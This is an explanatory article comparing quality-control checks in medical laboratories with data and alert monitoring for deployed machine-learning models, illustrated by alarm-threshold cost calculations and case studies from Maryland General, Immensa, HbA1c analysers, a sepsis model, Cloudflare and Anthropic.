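Repeating a test has the same weakness as repeating a control until it passes. Çinpolat's laboratory avoids this by sending every repeat of a held test to a specialist, even if the second result looks normal.

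The burden of false alarms depends on what each alarm sets off:

cost per fault found = cost of responding to one alarm ÷ positive predictive value

In the 49-laboratory study of delta checks, about 5% of the episodes that triggered an alarm had a testing problem. If staff can rule out a problem in 5 minutes by looking at the tube and the patient's record, they spend just over an hour and a half for each problem they find. If every alarm led straight to a new blood draw, about 18 patients would have blood drawn unnecessarily for each problem found. A quick first step therefore makes a low predictive value tolerable, provided the step can detect the fault.

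### Five responses to a suspect input

A deployed model has similar options, but the team has to program most of them in advance.

The system can reject the input and return no prediction. The screen should then show that the input was rejected, because a user may read a blank result as low risk. Rejections also tend to be more common for some groups of patients than others. If one ward often leaves a field blank, its patients will lose the benefit of the model.

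The system can request the input again, by fetching the record a second time or asking the user to retake a photograph. This corrects a temporary fault such as an interrupted transfer. If the error is in the source, the same wrong value will come back, so the number of attempts needs a limit.

A system can use a fallback, such as a simpler model that doesn't need the missing feature. At Meta, Shankar and colleagues built checks to keep the current model in place if the training data for its replacement looked corrupted. The current model is then the fallback, and it gets out of date if the checks block replacements too often. A fallback can also hide a sustained fault, because users still get answers. The team should measure the fallback's accuracy beforehand and chart how often the system uses it.

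A deployed model can defer a call to a person for review. The Mayo Clinic's palliative care model handles 80,000 calls a day, so deferring even 1% of them would mean 800 reviews a day.

Finally, the system can continue with a warning. This causes the least disruption, but it helps only if the user sees the warning in time and knows what to do. A warning such as "Potassium is missing, so the predicted risk may be too low" is more useful than "data quality issue".

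If many inputs fail at once, handling them one by one will overwhelm the reviewers. It is better to stop automatic release until somebody has found the cause, as laboratories do when a control fails. Rimac and colleagues say that any system that releases results in real time needs a way to stop it at any moment.

### What teams do with their alerts

In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study with engineers who run models in production, the most common complaint about data errors was false alerts. One engineer said, "You typically ignore most alerts", and estimated that 90% of them needed no immediate action, though this describes urgency and is not a measured false alarm rate. Others described silencing alerts and said new team members dreaded their turn on call.

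One company had built a tool to reduce alert noise by recording which alerts engineers acted on. If engineers wrongly ignored an alert several times, such a tool may learn to suppress alerts about a real problem.

Engineers at Meta also silenced alerts before Shankar and colleagues developed GATE. They received an alert whenever the share of filled-in values for a feature dropped by more than 30%, and too many of these alerts were false. Some engineers got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of effort, and they eventually gave up the method. The engineers had asked for a system that caught most problems. They hadn't said that most alerts also had to be right, but they stopped paying attention when too many were false.

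*Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) reports a similar problem with text fields at Microsoft, where existing tools had high false positive rates and often needed human intervention. One likely reason is that a rule may accept only the exact values in past data, so a new product code would raise an alarm even if it had the usual two letters and four digits. *Auto-Validate* instead infers such patterns from a large collection of data.

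An alert is also more useful if it shows where to look. Engineers at Meta had spent several days searching for the cause of a drop in one model's performance. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most had at least one unusual statistic. Many features in the group that GATE ranked as most unusual concerned audio, which pointed to a fault with sound.

Reviews of the research suggest that poor alerts are still an unsolved problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) counts 15 studies that report poor alerts or badly set thresholds as a limitation and 19 that try to address them. It also lists repeated alerts about the same failure as an open problem. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), separate tools often monitor different parts of a pipeline in isolation, and some teams turn off monitoring because of useless alerts.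 Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 academic and industry publications and concluded that the literature often overlooks the difficulties practitioners face.

A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Hospitals may monitor the other tools themselves, but Dolin and colleagues describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

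### What one threshold costs

Suppose a model receives 10,000 records a day and one in 1,000 is faulty, the rate Sürmeli and colleagues give for wrong blood in tube. A reviewer needs 5 minutes per alarm and costs $60 an hour, so each review costs $5. A fault that gets through does $1,000 of harm on average. The team can choose one of three alarm thresholds. The strict one catches 50% of faults with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the middle one catches 80% with a rate of 1%, and the loose one catches 90% with a rate of 5%. The table shows the results for one day.

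| Threshold | Faults caught | False alarms | Review time | Review cost | Harm from missed faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Strict | 5 of 10 | 10 | 1¼ hours | $75 | $5,000 | $5,075 |
| Middle | 8 of 10 | 100 | 9 hours | $540 | $2,000 | $2,540 |
| Loose | 9 of 10 | 500 | 42 hours | $2,545 | $1,000 | $3,545 |

The middle threshold costs the least, even though fewer than one in 13 of its alarms is correct. A review is worth its cost if the chance of a fault is greater than the review cost divided by the harm, here 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%. The loose threshold adds 401 alarms to the middle threshold's and finds only one more fault. Those extra alarms are correct only 0.25% of the time, which is below the 0.5% needed to justify a review, although 1.8% of all the loose threshold's alarms are correct.

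The choice of threshold depends most on the estimated harm from a missed fault, which is usually the least certain number. The strict threshold is cheapest if a missed fault costs between $15 and $155, and the loose one is cheapest above about $2,000. The choice also depends on the fault rate. If only one record in 10,000 were faulty, the strict threshold would be cheapest even at $1,000 per missed fault.

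An automatic recheck can change the choice of threshold. Suppose the system fetches each flagged record again for one cent, and this clears 90% of the false alarms without clearing any real faults. With the loose threshold, reviewers would then see 59 alarms a day instead of 509, and the total cost would fall to about $1,300. The middle threshold would still cost about $2,090, because most of its cost comes from the faults it misses.

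The example assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognised only three in four, the middle threshold would let through 4 faults a day instead of 2, and its total would rise to $4,540. The example also assigns no cost to delaying a sound record, though the delay matters if a patient is waiting for treatment.

### Actions that cannot be undone

When a model only gives advice, a person can often catch a fault after the prediction, but an agent may already have acted by then. Checking a sample afterwards may be enough for mistakes that take a few minutes to fix, such as filing a document in the wrong folder. If the agent has sent money to a fraudster or deleted the only copy of a file, a later alarm, including a warning attached to its final answer, can at best prevent the next mistake.

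Suppose each of the 10,000 inputs leads to a payment, and a faulty one loses $50,000 that can't be recovered. The middle threshold passes 9,892 inputs, of which 2 are faulty. Each input that passes therefore carries an expected loss of about $10, twice the cost of a review. On these numbers, a person should review every payment before it is made, whether or not the check raised an alarm.

Approving all of them would take 833 hours a day. It is more practical to make fewer actions irreversible. An agent can move files to a recycle bin that keeps them for 30 days, save emails as drafts, or schedule payments so that someone can still cancel them. If only 100 actions a day remained irreversible, approval would take about 8 hours. At one fault per 1,000 actions, the reviewer would approve sound requests for ten days on average before seeing a faulty one, and could easily stop reading carefully.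 Requiring independent evidence, such as a call to the supplier on a number already on file, would help.

Repeating a request is harmless when the agent is only reading a record, but if a payment request times out, the bank may already have made the payment, and a second request could make it pay twice. Giving each payment a unique number lets the bank recognise the repeat and ignore it. Stopping a task halfway can also do damage. If an agent has cancelled a patient's old appointment and the system then holds the new booking, the patient is left without an appointment. The system should therefore check all the inputs before the agent takes the first step it cannot reverse.

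## Failures in laboratories and in deployed models

A check can detect a fault without protecting anyone if nobody acts on the result. In several of the seven failures below, someone had evidence of the problem weeks or months before the organisation stopped it. Three of the failures happened in medical laboratories and four in deployed software, which ranged from a simple hospital reminder to a large language model.

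### Failed controls that staff edited

From June 2002 to August 2003, the laboratory at Maryland General Hospital in Baltimore sent out HIV and hepatitis C results from a faulty analyser. Readings from the control samples showed that patients' results might be wrong. *Maryland lab case little to learn, lots to remember* (Paxton, 2005) reports that the laboratory edited these readings to bring them within the acceptable range, ignored confirmatory tests that contradicted its own results, and kept using the analyser despite repeated complaints from staff.

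The fault came to light when an analyst wrote to the city's health officials in December 2003, according to Westgard QC's *Maryland General*. The officials forwarded the letter to state regulators, who began a limited inspection in January. By then the hospital had been sending these tests to an outside laboratory since August, but The Advocate (2004) reports that it had not told the patients, who numbered more than 400. Paxton gives a later estimate of at least 460. In Capital News Service's *State officials say hospital took too long to warn of faulty HIV* (2004), the hospital attributed the errors to two workers, conceded that poor training may have contributed, and ruled out malicious intent.

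Most of the suspect results were probably correct. The Advocate (2004) reports that by April 2004 retests had confirmed every HIV result checked, though the hospital was still looking for 180 patients. Three hepatitis C results had changed from negative to positive, but those patients may have caught the infection after the first test. If 460 people were affected, about 280 had been retested, so roughly 1% of the results had changed. A faulty analyser can still give mostly correct answers on a yes-or-no test because many patients' readings are far from the cut-off.

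Staff could not have known this when they released the results. More control samples would not have helped, because the same people could have edited those too. The laboratory needed software that blocked release after a failed control and kept the original reading on file. Maryland General is an extreme case of a habit that some laboratories still admitted to in the 2025 survey.

### A positivity rate below 1%

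In September 2021, NHS Test and Trace, which ran England's mass testing for COVID-19, began sending specimens to a Wolverhampton laboratory owned by a private company, Immensa. The laboratory used PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material. It counted a specimen as positive if the signal passed a threshold, which Immensa's staff had set wrongly.

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which absorbed Test and Trace that October, published the official account, *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*. Between 2 September and 12 October, the laboratory carried out 417,000 tests and reported 9,000 positives. UKHSA had expected 52,000 positives, so it first estimated 43,000 false negatives, which it later revised to about 39,000. On the revised figure, the laboratory missed about four in five infections.

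People with a false negative result had no reason to isolate. *Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative test results* estimates that the errors led to about 55,000 additional infections in the worst-affected parts of South West England, or around 1.5 for each false negative. The estimate comes from a model and is very uncertain. The number of additional reported cases it is based on could be from 6,000 to 34,000.

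Before testing began, Immensa submitted a comparison with two other sets of results, in which its test found every positive and gave no false positives. Either the comparison was not sensitive enough to reveal the wrong threshold, or staff set the threshold wrongly afterwards. The contract also had five performance indicators, including turnaround time, capacity and the share of tests without a usable result, but a laboratory could do well on all five while getting most of its positive specimens wrong.

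UKHSA found no evidence that Test and Trace monitored Immensa's quality controls once the contract was running. The investigation covered the government's management, not Immensa's actions, so it does not establish what the laboratory's control samples showed. Those results would depend on how much virus the samples contained. A threshold that rejects many patients' specimens can still pass a control containing a lot of virus, but it would fail one just above the correct cut-off.

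The daily monitoring report already included a useful statistic, each laboratory's positivity rate, and Immensa's was below 1% on most days. The team that produced the report did not actively monitor this rate, because it depended heavily on where the specimens came from. For example, people with symptoms at a drive-in centre test positive far more often than care home staff in routine screening.

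This was a fair objection to a simple control chart. At about 10,000 tests a day and an expected rate of 12.5%, 3 SD limits based on chance alone would be 11.5% and 13.5%, and a change in the mix of specimens could easily push a sound laboratory's rate outside them. But even very wide limits would have caught a rate below 1%.

However, a chart of the laboratory's own history would have been misleading. The contract was new and the low rates began within days, so they would have become the baseline. The rate then jumped three times, to as much as 18.9% in late September. UKHSA does not explain these jumps. On the chart, they would have looked like the fault, although the results on some of those days may have been closer to the truth. Finding the fault required comparing the laboratory's results with those of other laboratories that received similar specimens.

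Local staff made nearly that comparison on 22 and 30 September, when they pointed out that the positivity rate at a test site in Weston-super-Mare had dropped after its specimens started going to Immensa. The site's visitors were presumably much the same as before, so the laboratory was the likely cause. UKHSA found no evidence that anyone investigated, and calls this a significant missed opportunity. The laboratory had been running for 20 days by 22 September and continued for another 20.

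The public had noticed even earlier that people who tested positive on a lateral flow test, a quick test for use at home, were getting negative PCR results. The first recorded report came from Bristol on 8 September. But the reviewers concentrated on the lateral flow tests and, according to an internal review, assumed that "it could not possibly be the laboratories or PCR tests". Concerns about personal data also delayed matching each person's two results.

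On 7 October, an analysis found that the contradictory pairs were concentrated in the South West. Staff then traced individual barcodes to Immensa, and UKHSA suspended testing there on 12 October, 34 days after the Bristol report. The decisive evidence came from comparing each person's two results and pooling the disagreements, much as laboratories can pool failed delta checks.

Six months earlier, in early 2021, Welsh public health staff had warned that the same laboratory's positivity rate seemed too high under a previous contract. The warning went unresolved. Test and Trace forwarded Immensa's own explanation to them without further analysis, and nobody can find a reply to their more detailed report. UKHSA now recommends a set of indicators for each contracted laboratory, with defined triggers for an investigation.

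### Calibrators that drifted within their specification

Doctors use HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood glucose, to diagnose diabetes. In 2024, some English laboratories using one model of Trinity Biotech analyser began to report HbA1c values that were too high. The problem affected 16 hospital trusts, according to Pulse's *GPs with patients impacted by faulty diabetes tests to come forward*.

Several checks detected the bias. A safety notice from the UK's medical device regulator, *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (MHRA, 2025), dates the first report to April 2024. The evidence included disagreements between analysers, changes in patients' results over time, and high readings in external quality assessment, in which an organiser sends the same specimens to many laboratories and compares their results. *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK* (Freeman, 2026) adds that some laboratories'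 own control samples had shown the bias, as an "intermittent issue".

The manufacturer sent customers three notices that autumn. In the first, at the end of September, it mentioned eight complaints and recommended running controls at the start and end of each run and after every 50 specimens. In the third, on 25 October, it attributed the problem to a combination of causes, including the probe needle guide, a part that made carryover (contamination of one specimen with traces of the previous one) more likely.

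Another cause was the calibrators, the materials of known value that set the analyser's scale. Every batch had met the manufacturer's specification, but earlier batches were near its lower limit and recent ones were near its upper limit. For example, if the specification allows a deviation of 3%, one batch can be 2% low and the next 2% high, which raises patients' results by about 4%. A patient whose result would have been 46 mmol/mol would then get 48, the UK threshold for diabetes.

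Each batch was within its limits, so the manufacturer could have seen the change only by charting successive batches, as the 10-x rule does with control results. The company said it would introduce this kind of statistical control for its calibrator and control values. If the same manufacturer assigns both sets of values, they can drift together and hide the error. The MHRA advised laboratories to monitor the analyser with independent control material.

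In Westgard QC's *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* (2026), a group that includes clinical leads from the NHS and the external assessment schemes reports that some other laboratories judged their performance against the average of laboratories using the same method. This comparison hid the bias, because each laboratory looks normal if all of them read high. The group also states that averages of patients' results, which very few laboratories used, would have revealed the bias months earlier.

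The group shows no data for this claim, but it is plausible. A 4% bias on a typical result of 45 mmol/mol is 1.8 mmol/mol, or 0.15 SD if patients' results have an SD of 12 mmol/mol. A simple average can detect a bias of that size with about 400 results. The manufacturer's maintenance schedule equates six months with 15,000 measurements, or about 80 a day, so one analyser would produce 400 results in five days. An intermittent or gradually growing bias would take longer to detect.

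Diagnosis records also support the claim. Freeman describes a retrospective analysis that found an unexpected spike in diabetes and pre-diabetes diagnoses around July and August 2024. The spike appeared where laboratories used the Trinity analyser, but not where they used a competitor's.

Freeman writes that up to 55,000 people were misdiagnosed, but BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests* gives 55,000 as the number who needed another test. Luton and Dunstable, the best-documented hospital, invited more than 11,000 patients for retesting, and about three quarters came. Of the repeat results, 45% differed from the first by more than the method's tolerance. The diagnosis changed from diabetes to pre-diabetes for 21% of patients, and from pre-diabetes to normal for another 21%. If these are percentages of everyone retested, about 3,500 people had their diagnosis changed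 in one of these ways.

Some of those changes would have happened even with a perfect analyser. People were recalled because their first result was above a threshold, and some results just above it will fall below it by chance on a retest. Patients may also have changed their diet or started treatment. Comparing affected places with unaffected ones avoids much of this problem. NHS England's *National Diabetes Audit (NDA) HbA1c Analyser Issue Detailed Analysis File* compares new diagnoses with those in the same month of the previous year, separately for practices that used an affected laboratory and for a control group.

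It is also unclear how long the fault lasted. South Tees Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust gives exact dates for its own tests, from 1 July to 22 November 2024, and blames the supply of calibrator material. The manufacturer issued a new calibrator that November, but in 2025 the MHRA still saw evidence that the bias might be continuing in some laboratories. A control chart can show that a method is biased, but somebody must have the authority to stop using the method. Freeman lists the lack of clear responsibility for stopping the tests among the possible contributing causes.

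### Hospital alerts after a change upstream

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) attributes the decision to spurious alerts caused by the change in patients during the COVID-19 pandemic.

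Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that daily alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer inpatients. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. For a hospital with 800 inpatients and a 9% baseline, the upper 3 SD limit for a proportion is about 12%, so a daily chart of this share would have shown the change clearly.

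It would not have shown whether the alerts were wrong. The data reaching the model were correct, so no format or range check could have flagged them. Many of the patients were seriously ill, and hospitals had also postponed routine operations, so the remaining inpatients were sicker on average.

The model had performed poorly even before the pandemic. In a separate evaluation at the same hospital, using admissions from 2018 and 2019, Wong and colleagues found that it identified only 33% of patients with sepsis, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. This performance would have looked normal on a chart with a 2019 baseline, and only a comparison with patients' actual diagnoses could show that it was poor.

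A change in inputs can also make alerts disappear. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright and colleagues, 2016) describes a reminder for doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston to order a thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid, for a long time. The reminder was a fixed rule rather than a machine-learning model, but it depended on its inputs in the same way. When another system changed its internal code for amiodarone, the rule still checked for the old one.

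The troponin feature at the Mayo Clinic disappeared for nearly the same reason. The decline in Boston was slow because patients already taking the drug still had the old code in their records, and only new prescriptions used the new one. The fault lasted for years. Doctors are unlikely to notice a missing reminder, and one of the researchers found the problem by chance while demonstrating the software.

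A chart of the number of reminders per month could have revealed the decline if its limits had stayed fixed as the data changed. A known-answer test would have revealed it faster, but only if the test created a new prescription through the live ordering system, as a doctor would. A stored record with the old code would still have passed, as at the Mayo Clinic.

Wright and colleagues found three other malfunctions at the hospital. An accidental edit stopped a reminder about lead screening for children, a software upgrade caused many spurious alerts, and a fault in an external drug classification system led to suggestions of aspirin-like drugs for patients already taking one. They also surveyed the chief medical information officers of other organisations, and 27 of the 29 who answered had experienced at least one such malfunction. The survey shows that these faults are widespread, but it does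 not show how many alerts or patients they affect.

### A feature file that exceeded its limit

Cloudflare runs a network that many websites use to deliver and protect their pages. The network uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a feature file that lists its input variables. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its servers worldwide.

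*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's own account, traces the failure to a change in database permissions. After the change, a query that helped build the feature file returned duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software on the servers allowed up to 200. The faulty file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Visitors to many websites saw error pages.

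A check on the number of features detected the bad file, but Cloudflare's software responded by stopping ordinary web traffic because of a fault in one component. Staff at Maryland General made the opposite mistake when they let results through after a failed check. If Cloudflare's servers had rejected the new file and kept the last good one, the bot scores would only have been a few minutes out of date. On an older version of the software, requests still went through, but every one received a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots also blocked real visitors.

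An automated test detected the errors at 11:31 UTC, about ten minutes after they began. Finding the cause took much longer, partly because the symptoms came and went. The permissions change had reached only part of the database, so each five-minute update could produce a good file or a bad one. The engineers first suspected an attack. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24, and most traffic was back to normal by 14:30, about three hours after the errors began. Some services took until 17:06 to recover. Cloudflare does not give the total number of failed requests.

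Comparing the new file with the previous one would have been a simple safeguard. The list of features should change only when somebody changes the model, so exact rules could reject duplicate names or an unexplained jump from 60 features to more than 200. Checking the file where it is created protects every server at once. Cloudflare has said it will check its own configuration files as strictly as those its customers supply. Software teams often trust files from their own systems more than those from outside, although an internal fault can damage both.

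### Language-model requests on the wrong servers

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping faults that reduced the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. The users' prompts were sound, but the faults affected how Anthropic's servers handled them.

The first fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version with a longer context window, which lets the model read more text at once. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

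The second fault, which began on 25 August, was a bad setting on some servers that occasionally made the model produce an out-of-place token, such as a Thai or Chinese character in the middle of an English answer. The third began when a software change exposed an error in a compiler, the program that translates the model's code for the chips it runs on. The error sometimes excluded the most probable next token from selection.

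Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tested new versions on small groups of users first, but these checks did not reveal the three faults. One reason the company gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss it. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had noticed problems. The faults produced different symptoms on different types of server, which made users' complaints look inconsistent.

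Users' reports led to the investigation. Complaints increased after the change on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. It corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and took until mid-September to apply the fix everywhere.

A small set of fixed prompts would have had little chance of catching the first fault early. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, 15 independent requests have an 11% chance of including a misrouted one. A 95% chance requires about 370 requests, and even then the misrouted answers might look normal. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server as the first, so a test would need hundreds of separate conversations rather than one long one. Routing logs would have been better evidence, because an exact check could compare the type of server that handled each request with the type it was meant for.

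The stray characters were much easier to recognise. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters before it releases changes. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems, which is closer to how laboratories use control samples.

### How the faults came to light

The fault at Cloudflare was the only one of the seven that an automated check found within minutes, and the only one that mostly produced errors instead of plausible results. The others produced normal-looking test results, alerts or answers, or failed to produce a reminder that nobody was expecting. These faults lasted weeks, months or years, except the one affecting the sepsis alerts, where the number of alerts made the change obvious.

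In three of the cases, people outside the normal monitoring supplied much of the early evidence: the analyst who wrote to Baltimore's health officials, the people with contradictory COVID-19 tests, and Claude's users. Such complaints are a useful check because they don't depend on the assumptions behind the monitoring, but they are hard to interpret. Test and Trace's operations centre typically logged 8,000 issues and incidents a month, and a company with millions of users will receive complaints about its model every day, whether or not anything has changed.

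A team can make complaints more useful by recording what they have in common, such as the laboratory, type of server or software version. Each contradictory test in the Immensa case could have been an ordinary error in a home test, but the fault became clear within days once analysts grouped the tests by region and then by laboratory.

### What case reports leave out

Case reports can't be used to calculate how often a check works, because they describe faults that became serious enough to investigate. When a laboratory rejects a bad calibrator before using it, or a server refuses a damaged file, there is usually nothing to report. The reagent fault at Peking Union is a partial exception, since the laboratory published an analysis of how patient results could have revealed it. Even so, a collection of failures will make almost any check look worse than it is.

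Case reports also leave out false alarms. The low positivity rate at Immensa is obvious in hindsight because investigators know which laboratory to look at. If Test and Trace had charted daily positivity rates at 30 properly working laboratories for the same 41 days with 3 SD limits, it would have had about three false alarms by chance, assuming the rates were independent and normally distributed. Changes in the mix of specimens would have caused many more. We cannot tell from the investigation whether staff would have picked out Immensa among these false alarms.

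The accounts also have gaps that depend on who wrote them. UKHSA examined its predecessors but not the laboratory, and Cloudflare and Anthropic each investigated themselves. Companies that publish detailed accounts may differ from those that don't. None of the seven failures involves an agent that acted on a wrong tool result, so the best evidence on agents still comes from the simulated faults described earlier.

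The last column of the table therefore labels the support for each check as "evidence" or "hindsight". "Evidence" means that the check, or data it would have used, showed the problem at the time or in a later analysis. "Hindsight" means that the check should have worked, given what is now known about the fault, but nobody has tested it on that case. Neither kind of support includes a false alarm rate.

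| Failure | Check that could have caught it or limited the harm | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland General, 2002–2003 | Control samples, with software that blocks release and prevents edits | Evidence that the controls gave a warning; hindsight for the block |
| Immensa, 2021 | Positivity rate compared with other laboratories, or for one test site before and after the switch | Evidence from rates recorded at the time |
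| HbA1c analysers, 2024–2025 | External quality assessment | Evidence; it showed the bias, but testing continued |
| HbA1c analysers, 2024–2025 | Averages of patients' results | Hindsight; experts assert it, and the spike in diagnoses supports it |
| Michigan sepsis model, 2020 | Daily share of patients with an alert | Evidence of a change from counts at 24 hospitals, but not of wrong alerts |
| Boston amiodarone reminder | New test prescription sent through the live system | Hindsight, though a demonstration revealed the fault by chance |
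| Cloudflare, 2025 | Comparison with the previous feature file, keeping the old file if the new one fails | Hindsight; the existing limit detected the file but caused a crash |
| Anthropic, 2025: misrouted requests | Exact comparison of intended and actual server type | Hindsight |
| Anthropic, 2025: stray characters | Test for unexpected characters in answers to fixed prompts | Hindsight; Anthropic added such a test afterwards |
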